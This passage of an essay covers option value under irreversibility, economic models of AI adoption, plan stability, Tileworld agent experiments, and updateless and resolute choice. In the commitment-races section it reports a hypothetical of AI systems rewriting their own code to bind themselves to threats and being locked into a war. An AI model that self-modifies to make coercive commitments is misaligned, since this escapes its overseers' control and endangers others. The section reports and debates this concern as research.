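| It can deploy later, and will have learned the outcome by then | 30 |
| It can deploy later, but will have learned nothing | 6 |
| It must deploy now or never | 0 |

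The quasi-option value is the gap between the first two rows, 30 − 6 = 24. Traeger calls the gap between the last two rows, here 6, the *simple option value*. It measures what a second chance to deploy is worth if no news arrives.

The Dixit–Pindyck value compares the best the agent can do in the first row with the best it can do in the last row:

max(16, 30) − max(16, 0) = 14

It is lower than the quasi-option value because it also counts the 10 that the agent loses by not deploying in the first period.

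The two measures correct the net present value rule differently. An agent that uses the quasi-option value should add the simple option value to it, and deploy now only if the project's net present value is higher than the total. Here 16 is less than 24 + 6, so the agent should wait. With the Dixit–Pindyck value, the agent should wait if the value is positive and can use the ordinary rule if it is zero.

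The quasi-option value of 24 is the right hurdle for the first-period gain, as in Graham-Tomasi's rule, but it is too low a hurdle for the net present value of the whole project. If the first-period gain were 20, the net present value would be 26, which is more than 24, while waiting would be worth 30.

The quasi-option value can also be positive when the agent should not wait. If the first-period gain were 25, deploying now would be worth 31 and the agent should deploy. The quasi-option value would still be 24, because an agent that had waited would benefit from learning, but the Dixit–Pindyck value would fall to zero.

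The quasi-option value is also distinct from the value of information, as Hanemann showed in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989). The value of information is the most the agent should give up to get the news. In this example, the agent can get 16 without the news and 30 if it arrives before the second period, so the value of information is 14.

### How high the bar should be

In the example all the news arrives at once, but the prospects of a mine or a power station change every day. Dixit and Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) covers this case. An agent can pay a cost *I*, which it can never recover, to get a project worth *V*. The value *V* moves up and down at random in percentage terms, and the agent can invest whenever it likes. It should wait until *V* reaches a threshold *V*\*:

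*V*\* = *I* × *b* / (*b* − 1)

where *b* = ½ − (*r* − *d*)/*s*² + √( [(*r* − *d*)/*s*² − ½]² + 2*r*/*s*² )

Here *r* is the interest rate, *s* is the volatility of the project's value, and *d* is the share of that value the agent forgoes each year it waits. Since *b* is greater than one, the threshold is always higher than the cost. The agent gives up the option of waiting when it invests, so the project has to be worth enough to cover the loss of that option as well as the cost.

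| Interest rate | Share forgone each year by waiting | Volatility | Threshold as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 10% | 1.42 |
| 4% | 4% | 20% | 2.00 |
| 4% | 4% | 40% | 3.73 |
| 4% | 8% | 20% | 1.39 |
| 8% | 4% | 20% | 2.78 |

With moderate volatility, the agent should commit to a project only once it is worth twice what it costs. More volatility raises this threshold, because an agent that waits can invest if the news is good and decline if it is bad. A higher interest rate also raises it, since the agent gains more by postponing the payment. The threshold is lower when the agent loses more by waiting.

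The formula assumes that the option never expires, that no rival can take the project, and that the agent knows what the project is worth today. The last assumption is a weak point for an optimiser, which may pick a project that clears the threshold only because the optimiser's curse has inflated its estimated value.

Some evidence suggests that people and firms wait as the theory predicts. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental evidence on the irreversebility effect*, gave subjects a portfolio choice followed by an investment choice, and varied how much information they could expect between the two choices. Subjects who expected more information initially took more reversible positions, which strongly supported Henry's result. Outside the laboratory, *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* examines when Canadian copper mines added capacity, and how much they added.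 The option model fitted these decisions well, and the study rejected the net present value rule.

These results make it harder to claim that people ignore the value of waiting. But the experiment made future information an explicit part of the task, whereas a manager has to notice that useful news is coming. A mining company also has regular experience with volatile copper prices, and will see next year's price whether or not it expands. Someone planning an unprecedented project has no such experience, and can't count on comparable information arriving while they wait.

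### When the effect fails

In a simple choice between acting and waiting, more information can turn a decision to act into a decision to wait, but never the reverse. This is because the information raises the value of waiting but cannot raise the value of an irreversible step that the agent has already taken. Attanasi and Montesano (2010) prove this in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* for models in which the benefits of the two periods are added together.

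Graham-Tomasi shows that the effect can hold even when the agent also chooses how much to do. In his more general model, the owner can develop any fraction of the land, with diminishing returns, and still develops no more when expecting to learn than when not. But the effect may fail when the first choice changes how much the agent can gain from the second.

Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the prospect of learning can make a firm invest more in something it cannot undo. His firm buys machinery before it knows the price of its product and hires workers later. Suppose output is *K*^¼ × *L*^½, where *K* is machinery and *L* is labour, and the price will be 1 or 3 with equal probability. If the firm will learn the price before hiring, it should buy about 56% more machinery than if it had to hire without knowing. It plans to hire many workers if the price is high, and the extra machinery will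 make those workers more productive. If the firm learns the price first, the return on machinery depends on the average of the squared price, which is 5. Otherwise, it depends on the square of the average price, which is 4. The best amount of machinery is proportional to the square of that number, so the ratio between the two cases is (5/4)², or about 1.56.

*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) explains a general test devised by Epstein. The test uses the value of slightly increasing the first-period choice, as a function of what the agent later believes. Better information lowers the best first-period choice if this function is concave (curves downwards) and raises it if the function is convex. For the firm, this effect depends on how easily workers can replace machines and how fast returns diminish.

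Narain and colleagues nevertheless argue that the effect holds more widely than this literature suggests. They show that two conditions other economists had thought necessary are only sufficient, so the effect can hold without them. They also define the effect differently, as a move towards whichever first choice leaves the agent most flexible, and the firm does show the effect under that definition. They regard the remaining exceptions as special cases that probably have little practical importance. One exception, which *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also describes, is an agent that is very unwilling to have more in one period than in another.

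The principle may hold under the new definition, but the practical advice is weaker, because an agent can no longer assume that the smaller or later investment is the flexible one. The firm keeps its options open by buying a large factory, which looks like overcommitment from the outside.

### When caution is irreversible or expensive

Precautions can be irreversible too. Charles Kolstad examined this problem in a 1996 paper on pollution that accumulates, such as greenhouse gases. These gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, but a society that builds equipment to control them can't get its money back if the damage turns out to be small.

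The same arithmetic then favours delaying the precaution. Suppose a sea wall costs 15 and would prevent a flood loss of 50, and the flood has a 40% chance of happening next period. Building now has a net present value of 0.4 × 50 − 15 = 5. If the town will learn whether the flood is coming in time to build, waiting is worth 0.4 × (50 − 15) = 14. The irreversibility effect therefore does not inherently favour safety. If the town also risked losing a neighbourhood for good while it waited, it would have to weigh that loss against the unrecoverable cost of the wall. Stopping a plan raises the same problem when stopping means demolishing what exists.

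Delay usually has other costs as well. In the two-period example, these changes would have to be large before the agent should deploy at once:

| Change to the example | Waiting is still better if |
|---|---|
| The agent discounts second-period payoffs | it values them at more than 42% of first-period payoffs |
| The opportunity may disappear during the wait | the chance of losing it is below 47% |
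| The news may not arrive | the chance that it arrives is above 42% |
| The news may be wrong | it is right more than 74% of the time |

Each row changes only one thing, but several smaller problems can combine to produce the same result. An agent with a 25% chance of losing the opportunity and a 30% chance of learning nothing would expect about 17 from waiting, barely more than the 16 from deploying now. Waiting also stops being worthwhile if every review ends with another delay, since the agent then never collects the 50.

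### When information comes only from use

So far we have assumed that the agent learns by waiting. But the problems with many plans only become apparent when someone tries them, which is the central difficulty in Collingridge's dilemma. In such cases the agent learns nothing by waiting. Waiting in the example would then be worth 6 instead of 30, and deploying now would be better.

But the agent may be able to deploy on a small scale first. Suppose a 10% pilot yields a tenth of the first-period gain and reveals the outcome before the second period. The agent can expand if the news is good. If the news is bad, it can't withdraw the pilot, but it loses only a tenth as much:

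0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 6 = 28.6

The pilot yields most of the 30 that an agent would get if information were free, and it is far better than deploying everything at once.

Attanasi and Montesano use the term *testing value* for the extra value of information that comes from acting, as distinct from the waiting value of information that arrives with time. In the example, an agent with no other way to learn gains 28.6 − 16 = 12.6 from the chance to run the pilot. If time alone would reveal the outcome, the pilot would add nothing.

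In the 1980s, the economists Miller and Lad, and separately Freeman, showed that when developing land is the only way to learn about the effects, the best policy is to develop at least a small part of it. Freeman assumed that any amount of development, however small, reveals everything, so the ideal pilot is as small as possible. In the example, a pilot covering a fraction *x* of the full deployment is worth 30 − 14*x*, so a 1% pilot is better than a 10% one.

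Attanasi and Montesano doubt that real tests work like this. Felling a few trees reveals little about whether clearing a forest will wipe out a species, and an oil company is more likely to find oil the deeper it drills. They therefore assume that the chance of learning rises with the amount of development.

That assumption can change which pilot is best. If a 10% pilot has only a 10% chance of revealing the outcome, it is worth 9.2, well below the 16 from full deployment. If the chance of learning always equals the fraction deployed, the best choice is to deploy about 71% at once, which is worth 18. A 10% pilot is better than full deployment only if it has at least a 42% chance of revealing the outcome. Before running a small trial, an agent therefore has to judge whether the harm it fears would show up at that scale.

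Testing can make an agent more or less cautious. In Attanasi and Montesano's model, some owners who would otherwise leave all the land undeveloped develop part of it to learn more. Others, who would otherwise develop all of it, hold part back because a test has become worthwhile.

The first stage of a long plan can also serve as a test, though often a poor one. Suppose the five-stage plan, which costs 100 and has an expected yield of 120, will turn out to yield either 165 or 75 with equal probability. If the agent learns which after two stages, it will finish either way, so the plan is worth 20, the same as if it had learned nothing. If it learns after one stage, it can stop when the yield will be 75, which saves 5 and makes the plan worth 22.5. If it knew before starting, the plan would be worth 32.5. The information is therefore worth 12.5 before the start, 2.5 after one stage and nothing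 after two.

### How fast should a society adopt AI?

Economists have recently applied this reasoning to artificial intelligence. Their advice differs largely because they make different assumptions about how society discovers harm.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, each sector that has switched may be unable to switch back. The damage is proportional to the new technology's capabilities.

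In this model, society learns by watching time pass without a disaster. Suppose people start out believing there is a 40% chance that a disaster will come at some point. If it is coming, it has about a 10% chance of arriving each year. After 10 quiet years, their estimate should have dropped to about 20%, and after 20 years to about 8%.

A sector should switch to the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it in a disaster. That expected loss is the chance that the disaster is about to arrive, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times the resulting loss. As years pass without a disaster, more sectors meet this condition. The best path usually starts slowly and speeds up only when society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

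A faster-growing technology can justify slower adoption. When damages are large, faster growth makes a future disaster worse. It also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the next few years, so a short delay sacrifices comparatively little. As the growth rate approaches the rate at which society discounts the future, the best level of adoption drops to zero. Faster growth justifies slower adoption only after some initial period, because at first it can bring adoption forward by making the new technology superior sooner.

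Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. Firms may even adopt it in the wrong sectors first. For example, AI-made disinformation could be profitable for a social media company and disastrous for democracy. Sector-specific taxes could correct this. If governments can't set such taxes, they can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough. Acemoglu and Lensman call their model a first attempt and advise caution in interpreting it.

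In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) reaches a different conclusion by assuming that people discover harm only through use. In his two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the level of adoption, so people learn nothing by waiting. Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption about learning "lab learning".

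The table shows what his model implies when each unit of adoption brings a benefit of 1, a harmful technology does damage of 2, and second-period payoffs count 90% as much as first-period ones. The figures are calculated directly from the model's payoffs because some formulas in the January 2024 draft contain algebraic errors.

| Initial belief that AI is harmful | Best first-period adoption if reversible | Best first-period adoption if irreversible |
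|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 100% | 78% |
| 52% | 100% | 46% |
| 60% | 100% | 0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% |

A planner who ignored learning would adopt fully at any believed probability of harm below 50% and not at all above it. With reversible adoption, the chance to learn raises that limit to about 66%, so even a moderately pessimistic planner should adopt everywhere, watch for harm and withdraw if it appears. But if adoption is irreversible, a planner who believes harm is 40% likely should hold back part of the economy to be able to act on bad news. At 52%, the planner should adopt in just under half of the economy, accepting an expected loss in the first period to find out whether adoption is harmful.

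This model assumes that full adoption reveals within one period whether the technology is safe, which strengthens the case for speed. Gans notes that the argument only requires the planner to learn something that could change the next decision. But some harms build up slowly. If damage from the first period appears only in the third, the lack of visible damage in the first is poor evidence of safety, and the planner will have expanded use in the meantime. Acemoglu and Lensman's model has a related weakness, because a decade without a disaster is reassuring only if one could have occurred at the existing level of use.

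Which model is more useful depends on the harm. A laboratory may be able to test whether a system can help with a cyberattack before releasing it, but it can't test in the same way how a generation of pupils will learn with access to the system. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that it may be impossible to remove language models from secondary schools even after they are found to harm learning. But that harm would be discovered mainly through pupils using them. Schools therefore combine the irreversibility in Acemoglu and Lensman's model with the learning through use in Gans's. In Gans's model, partial adoption is best at moderate levels of concern.

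In an article for general readers, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while the damage can still be limited. This advice fits the 10% pilot better than his own model, in which a trial covering a tenth of the economy would detect a harmful technology only a tenth of the time. Small trials are more useful when researchers choose them for what they can reveal, for instance by comparing similar schools with and without the technology. They are less useful when the harm depends on scale, as it might if a job market absorbed the first few automated offices easily and then struggled with the rest.

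## When is it rational to hold to a plan already made?

An agent can have good reason to keep to a plan even if it would have chosen something else had it reconsidered. Reconsidering takes time, other people may be relying on the plan, and some rewards go only to agents whose future behaviour others can predict. These reasons can apply before the agent has spent anything, so keeping to a plan because of them is different from finishing it because most of the money has already gone.

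### Plans that resist reconsideration

Michael Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons why people form intentions about the future instead of deciding when the time comes. They have limited time to think, so it helps to do some of the thinking in advance, and they need to coordinate with other people and with their own later activities. Bratman's example is a plan to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. He still has to work out how to get to the airport, but the flight is part of a larger plan that rules out some options. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he is meeting a friend then, so he only has to compare a taxi with a bus.

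A plan is of little use to someone who reconsiders it every hour, so Bratman holds that an intention normally includes a disposition not to reconsider it. People still have to think again if they learn that they can't carry out the plan, but a further reason in favour of it gives them no cause to. The cases in between are harder, such as when someone who has decided to go to the theatre arrives to find that the tickets cost more than expected, or that a string quartet is playing nearby.

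In these cases the agent might do better by changing its plan, but reconsidering takes time and may disrupt other plans built around this one. If the improvement would not be worth the time and disruption, the theatregoer can reasonably buy the ticket, even though someone deciding from scratch would choose the quartet.

An agent usually can't tell whether reconsidering is worthwhile without doing the thinking it wanted to avoid, so people rely on habits about what to notice and what to ignore. Bratman judges these habits by how well they can be expected to satisfy the agent's rational desires in the long run. If the habit is good enough and the agent had good reason to adopt the plan, carrying it out is reasonable too.

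Suppose reconsidering costs 2, and one time in ten it turns up a plan worth 10 more. An agent that reconsiders every time pays 2 to gain 1 on average, so a habit of carrying on is better, although one time in ten it misses a net gain of 8. In general:

reconsider if probability of finding an improvement × size of the improvement > cost of reconsidering

The same rule can favour reconsidering even when improvements are very rare. If one plan in 100 has a flaw that would cause a loss of 1,000, checking for it is worth 10 on average. But an agent that formed its habits over 100 such plans has a 37% chance of never having met the flaw, so it may have learned that checking is a waste of time. A habit that works well for theatre tickets can therefore work badly for irreversible steps.

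Bratman also takes into account the benefits of being reliable. A friend is more willing to arrange lunch with someone who doesn't cancel whenever something slightly better comes up. Someone starting to write a book can justify early sacrifices more easily if they know they won't treat every difficulty as an excuse to give up.

Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, objects that Bratman's account puts too much weight on persistence. As he summarises it, Bratman supports stability on the grounds that acting on a plan changes the world in ways that favour continuing, that reconsidering takes time and effort, and that limited agents need habits of not reconsidering. Makowski thinks that this neglects the agent's surroundings. In an unstable environment people often drop parts of a plan without deliberating, and he proposes that plans should also be *plastic*,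 or flexible enough to meet the demands of the environment. The objection is compatible with Bratman's test, since a habit of holding firm will have poor long-run results wherever conditions change quickly. But it does mean that how firm a plan should be depends on the environment in which the agent will carry it out.

### The charge of rule-worship

In Bratman's two-level account, the agent judges its habits by their consequences, but a particular decision by whether a good habit produced it. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had already attacked a moral theory with the same structure. Suppose someone accepts the rule of keeping promises because it has good consequences. They have made a promise to a dying person on a desert island, and they can see that breaking it would be better for everyone. If consequences are the only reason for having the rule, they have no reason to follow it here,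 and Smart called doing so "superstitious rule-worship".

The objection also applies to plans. An agent might have an excellent habit of not reconsidering its plans and still see clearly that, this time, it should reconsider. If it keeps to the plan out of respect for the habit, it defeats the purpose of the habit.

Bratman replies by limiting the habits to cases that are not obvious. When it is obvious to the agent that reconsidering would be worthwhile, the agent must reconsider, unless it has a special reason to distrust its own judgement. He could instead have claimed that any good habit includes an exception for obvious cases, but he doesn't think a habit's good consequences guarantee this. For some purposes, an agent without the exception might do better.

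This answers Smart's objection, because the agent never knowingly follows a habit into a worse outcome. It helps less when a plan's drawbacks are hidden. The agent then sees no clear reason to stop, so the habit still applies, and on Bratman's theory each further step is reasonable until the evidence is plain. The exception for distrusting one's own judgement can also be misused. A dieter at a buffet has good grounds for ignoring a sudden conviction that the diet was a mistake, but a project's sponsor could give the same excuse for ignoring an accurate audit.

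### Testing commitment in Tileworld

In the late 1980s, computer scientists began to build Bratman's ideas into artificial agents, which made it possible to measure how much an agent gains by sticking to its plans. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulated world called Tileworld, a square grid with obstacles and holes. An agent earns points by filling the holes, which appear and disappear while it works. It has to choose a hole, plan a route and decide whether to keep going when the grid changes.

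Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version of the Tileworld grid in which the agent fills a hole by walking to it. They compared a cautious agent, which made a new plan after every step, with a normal agent, which did so after every four steps, and a bold agent, which did so only after carrying out its whole plan. They also varied how fast the grid changed and how long planning took. The grid kept changing while an agent planned, so if planning was slow, the hole it was planning to reach could disappear before it got there.

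Bold agents did best when planning was slow, because cautious agents spent so long thinking. Cautious agents caught up when the world changed fast and planning was quick. A bold agent that also replanned whenever its target vanished beat the more cautious agents throughout. It still saved most of the time that boldness saves, and it avoided the worst result, which is walking to a hole that is no longer there.

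Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* later repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where agents also had to buy fuel, build stockpiles and match the shapes of tiles to holes. It tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of each combination. The agents ignored options that conflicted with their current plan unless one looked important enough to trigger an override, and the degree of commitment set how easily an override was triggered. They did not replan on a timetable.

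More committed agents tended to score higher, although beyond a certain point further commitment made no difference. The most committed agent's advantage over the least committed was small in slow worlds, peaked at moderate rates of change and then declined. It was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest rates. Pollack explains the curve by two effects that grow with the rate of change. A faster world gives the agent more options and less time to think about them, so ignoring some of them helps more. But the agent also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so ignoring an opportunity does more harm.

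These experiments support Bratman's claim that an agent with limited time can do better by not reconsidering, even though it sometimes passes up a better option. They don't test whether an agent would notice that its plan was bad, because Kinny and Georgeff gave their agents perfect knowledge of the present state of the grid, with no effort needed to get it. An agent could be wrong about what would happen next, but never about how far away a hole was or how many points it was worth. The successful bold agent, for example, learned immediately that its target had vanished, whereas the sponsor of a railway may need years and an expensive inquiry to learn that the reason for building it has gone.

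### When should an artificial agent reconsider?

The agents in Pollack's experiments follow a design that she, Bratman and David Israel published in 1988. By default, an agent filters out any option that conflicts with its plan. A quick check, the *filter override*, can let such an option through for full deliberation. The check must take much less computation than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate about everything. A check this quick will make mistakes, because if it always predicted the result of deliberation, deliberation would be unnecessary.

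The 1988 design did not specify what the check should look for. Fabrizio Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (2024), argues that later proposals are either too closely tied to one task or require too much computation. Pollack and Ringuette's Tileworld agent reopened its plan when a new hole was worth sufficiently more points than the current one. This check takes little computation but is of no use to an agent that isn't collecting points. Replanning after a fixed number of steps works for any task, but its timing doesn't depend on anything that has happened. Comparing the overall desirability of the two options would respond to the right things, but it takes about as much computation as deliberating.

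Cariani's solution is to compare options on one feature at a time, using only features that the agent knows at little or no cost. The agent should reconsider if, for at least one such feature *i*:

value of the alternative on *i* − value of the current plan on *i* > threshold for *i*

The alternative must also be an answer to a question that the plan has already settled, such as which hole to fill next.

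Suppose the agent is heading for a hole worth 5 points that is 6 steps away, and its thresholds are 3 points and 4 steps. A hole worth 9 points appears 20 steps away. The gain of 4 points passes the threshold, so the agent deliberates, and it may well decide that the new hole is too far away. If the new hole were instead worth 7 points and 4 steps away, the agent would ignore it, because it is worth only 2 points more and is only 2 steps closer. Yet that hole offers 1.75 points per step, more than twice the current hole's 0.83. The designer could fix this by adding points per step to the list of features, but would have to think of it in advance.

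The check is also vulnerable to the optimiser's curse. Cariani allows features that the agent can only estimate, provided that the estimates are reliable and take little effort. Suppose the current plan is worth 100 on some feature, and the agent knows this because it has already begun. It compares the plan with ten alternatives that are each really worth 95, using estimates with a standard deviation of 10. The best-looking alternative will appear to be worth about 110 on average. An agent with a low threshold would keep stopping to consider alternatives that are worse than its plan. An agent therefore has a reason to persist even if thinking took no time or effort, because it knows more about the plan it is carrying out than about the alternatives.

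Features that the agent can't easily see have no effect on the check. Cariani thinks this is right, because most agents should not get stuck on difficult questions just to decide whether to deliberate. But it is a serious gap when a plan has hidden drawbacks, because the plan looks fine on every feature the agent can easily see, and the agent will not reconsider until the damage shows up in one of them. Reviews at fixed times are crude, as Cariani says, but they help here because the agent doesn't need to know in advance what kind of problem should trigger a review. Cariani has not tested his principle in simulations, and he calls for others to compare it with its rivals in Tileworld and elsewhere.

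### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

So far the agent has kept to its plan because reconsidering takes time and effort. The agent faces a different problem when it can foresee that it will want to abandon the plan later, but would prefer now to keep to it.

People often come to prefer a small reward to a larger, later one just as the small reward becomes available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* explains that this can happen because of how people and other animals discount the future. One formula with this effect divides the size of a reward by one plus the delay in days. If someone can have £50 in 10 days or £100 in 13 days, the values today are about 4.5 and 7.1, so they prefer to wait for the £100. Ten days later, the values are 50 and 25, so they take the £50.

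Consider a worker who is deciding whether to save for retirement. The numbers show what each outcome is worth to her now:

- She spends the money today: 0.
- She puts it in an ordinary account. Next year she can:
  - leave it there until she retires: 30
  - withdraw it for a holiday: −5, after fees.
- She puts it in a locked account, which has a higher fee but can't be opened before she retires: 20.

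Next year, with the holiday in prospect, she will prefer to withdraw the money. What happens depends on how she makes decisions.

| Type of agent | How it decides | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Adopts the plan that looks best now, and assumes it will follow it | Opens the ordinary account, then takes the holiday | −5 |
| Sophisticated | Predicts its later choices and treats them as fixed | Opens the locked account | 20 |
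| Resolute | Adopts the plan that looks best now, and then keeps to it | Opens the ordinary account and leaves the money there | 30 |

The naive agent does worse than if it had never tried to save. The sophisticated agent puts its money in a locked account, much as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. If the bank offered no locked account, it would spend the money today, knowing that it could not rely on itself. The resolute agent does best and pays nothing for a locked account.

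A lock also prevents the agent from responding to news. Suppose the worker might have an emergency next year, in which case withdrawing the money would be worth 80. If she would otherwise take the holiday, the lock is worth buying only when the chance of an emergency is below about 29%. At 10%, the locked account is worth 20, while an unlocked one is worth only 3.5 because she will probably spend the money on the holiday. A resolute agent that made an exception for emergencies would expect 35. But it would have to tell an emergency from a holiday it badly wants, just when it is least impartial. An agent that can't may be better off with the lock.

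### The toxin puzzle

Critics question whether a rational agent could choose resolutely, even though doing so looks attractive in the savings example. The standard test is a puzzle that the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money will be in your account tomorrow morning, and you keep it whether or not you then drink. You may not hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for backing out.

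Most people would gladly accept a day of illness for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking can't change that. If you know that you won't drink, you presumably can't intend to, so you won't get the million.

Suppose you value the money at 100 and avoiding the illness at 1. A sophisticated agent has no way to bind itself and predicts that it won't drink, so it gets 0. A resolute agent forms the intention, drinks and gets 99. A naive agent might get 100 by sincerely expecting to drink and then changing its mind. The philosopher Edward McClennen rules this out with a version in which a machine also tests whether you are capable of carrying out the intention.

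McClennen and David Gauthier conclude that drinking is rational. In their view, a rational agent follows the way of deliberating that serves it best, even when some of the resulting actions do not. Agents that always choose the best action available at the time miss out on the million, so theirs is not the best way to deliberate. Critics find it absurd that rationality could require someone to make themselves ill for nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no consensus on this case, but philosophers widely agree that the self-torturer, who accepts one imperceptible increase in pain after another for money, should resist temptation.

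McClennen argued that Bratman's own theory supports drinking the toxin. Bratman says that stable plans are valuable partly because they help people coordinate, including with their future selves. Tonight's self needs tomorrow's self to cooperate, and a policy of sticking to one's plans would achieve this. Bratman replies that by tomorrow afternoon drinking will obviously do no good, and that his theory requires an agent to reconsider a plan in that situation. He accepts losing the million because he thinks drinking anyway would be rule-worship.

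In the puzzle, the agent benefits from being predictable, and gets that benefit before it has to act. It learns nothing unexpected between midnight and the afternoon, so drinking doesn't mean ignoring bad news. If the agent discovered at noon that the vial contained a lethal poison, resolute choice would give it no reason to drink, because a policy of drinking even then would not have been worth a million dollars. Resolute choice therefore justifies finishing a project after its estimated costs have doubled only if finishing it even then was part of a plan worth adopting.

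Bratman also suggests that the answer may be different for machines. A designer can install whichever habits of reconsideration work best in the long run, including resolute ones. The designer reasons only about the habits, and so never has to justify a rule while seeing that it gives the wrong result in the case at hand. This works for something like a Tileworld agent. But if the machine can ask why it has a rule, Smart's objection applies to it as it does to a reflective person.

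### Updateless choice

Some decision theorists go further than McClennen. An *updateless* agent follows the policy that looked best before it had learned anything about its situation. A policy is a set of instructions for every situation the agent might meet, so the agent can still react to what it sees, but it doesn't use what it sees to judge the policy again. Unlike a resolute agent, which keeps to a plan it actually made, an updateless agent also keeps to plans it would have made if it had thought of them in time.

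Updateless choice matters most when others can predict what the agent will do. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin illustrate this with Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare, which means driving straight on. Alice's opponent can predict her perfectly and moves first, and Alice sees the move before she responds. If both dare, they crash and Alice gets −10. If only Alice swerves, she gets −1, and if only her opponent swerves, she gets 0.

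Once her opponent has dared, Alice is better off swerving. But if she would swerve in that case, her opponent will predict it and dare, and she will get −1. If her policy is to dare whatever happens, her opponent will predict that and swerve, and she will get 0. So she does better with a policy of daring even when it would mean a crash, and against this opponent she never has to crash.

But some opponents might dare whatever Alice does. If the probability of meeting one is *p*, always daring is worth −10*p* to her, while swerving in response to a dare is worth −1. She should therefore swerve if *p* is above 10%. An updateless Alice makes this calculation using her initial estimate of *p*. If that estimate was 5%, she will dare even after seeing her opponent dare, because always daring looked better at the start.

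A puzzle called counterfactual mugging shows how far this reasoning can go. Omega, a reliable predictor, has tossed a fair coin. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided that you were someone who would pay $100 on tails. It landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes a version in which Omega returns the next week with the same request, based on the same toss. By the original odds, the deal is as good as before, so an agent that still reasons from those odds pays again, although it has known the result for a week. If Omega came every week for a year, the agent would pay $5,200 over the same coin toss.

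### Commitment races

An agent can gain by making commitments early if others respond to them. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this incentive could have disastrous results. In Chicken, the first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver then has to swerve, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

Some agents choose only by expected consequences and ignore history, such as whether someone made a threat in order to exploit them. These agents give in to credible threats, and make threats when they expect the victim to give in. When two of them interact, each therefore wants to commit first. An agent that works out what its rival will do before deciding has in effect moved second, even if it acts first, so careful thought about the rival can be a disadvantage.

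The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each has a reason to commit while it still knows little. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that resolve, early on, to punish anyone who bullies them, but they disagree about how large a share of the gains one can demand before it counts as bullying. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and their commitments lock them into a war that neither wanted.

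People make threats but rarely fight to the death over them. Kokotajlo thinks such conflicts could be harder for AI systems to avoid, because software can bind itself by changing its own code and can make the commitment more credible than a person could. Some systems may also be too powerful for their victims to retaliate against, so they would risk less by making threats. These are reasons for concern rather than a forecast, and Kokotajlo says he isn't certain the problem is a big one.

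Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, replied that a sensible agent would not reward this behaviour. Suppose two agents can share $10 if they agree on a split and get nothing otherwise. One commits to demanding $6. The other thinks $5 is fair, so it accepts with a probability just below 5/6. The first agent then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so it gains nothing by committing early. The second agent expects about $3.33 instead of the $4 it would get by giving in, but its response removes the incentive to make such demands. If the first agent sincerely thought $6 was fair, the two would lose about a sixth of the money on average, whereas they would lose all of it if the second agent refused outright.

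Kokotajlo agreed that rational agents would probably do something like this. But he pointed out that standard theories of rational choice don't recommend it, and an early AI system might follow one of those theories. Wei Dai, who devised an early version of updateless decision theory, doubted that the problem has a good solution even in theory. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but nobody knew how to turn that into a general rule. He accepted that he had no derivation from first principles.

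A later proposal, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, could escape the race by committing itself before simulating its rival. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author now claims only that, if both sides race and their demands conflict slightly, the solution could prevent the conflict from escalating into a disaster.

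### Commitments that can grow up

An agent that commits before it has thought may lack information, and it may also never have conceived of the possibility that makes its commitment a bad one. Macé and colleagues examine what an updateless agent should do when such a possibility occurs to it later.

Suppose Alice plans always to dare because she expects every opponent to swerve and has never imagined one who would dare regardless. Then an opponent dares, and she realises that some may be reckless. A *closed-minded* updateless agent sticks to its policy and risks a crash. An *open-minded* one asks what probability it should have given to reckless opponents at the start, had it thought of them, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. If Alice is open-minded and settles on 50%, she swerves, because always daring would have been worth −5 and swerving −1. If she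 settles on 5%, she keeps daring.

When an agent sees something she had failed to consider, she adds that possibility to her list and still judges policies from the starting point, rather than simply updating on what she has seen. This lets her correct an oversight without giving in to every threat.

A cunning opponent could also exploit this by daring just to make Alice think of reckless opponents. If she then gives way, she gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0.

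| Alice's policy if she thinks reckless opponents are common enough | Opponent who predicts her | Reckless opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded: keeps daring | 0 | −10 |
| Open-minded: gives way | −1 | −1 |

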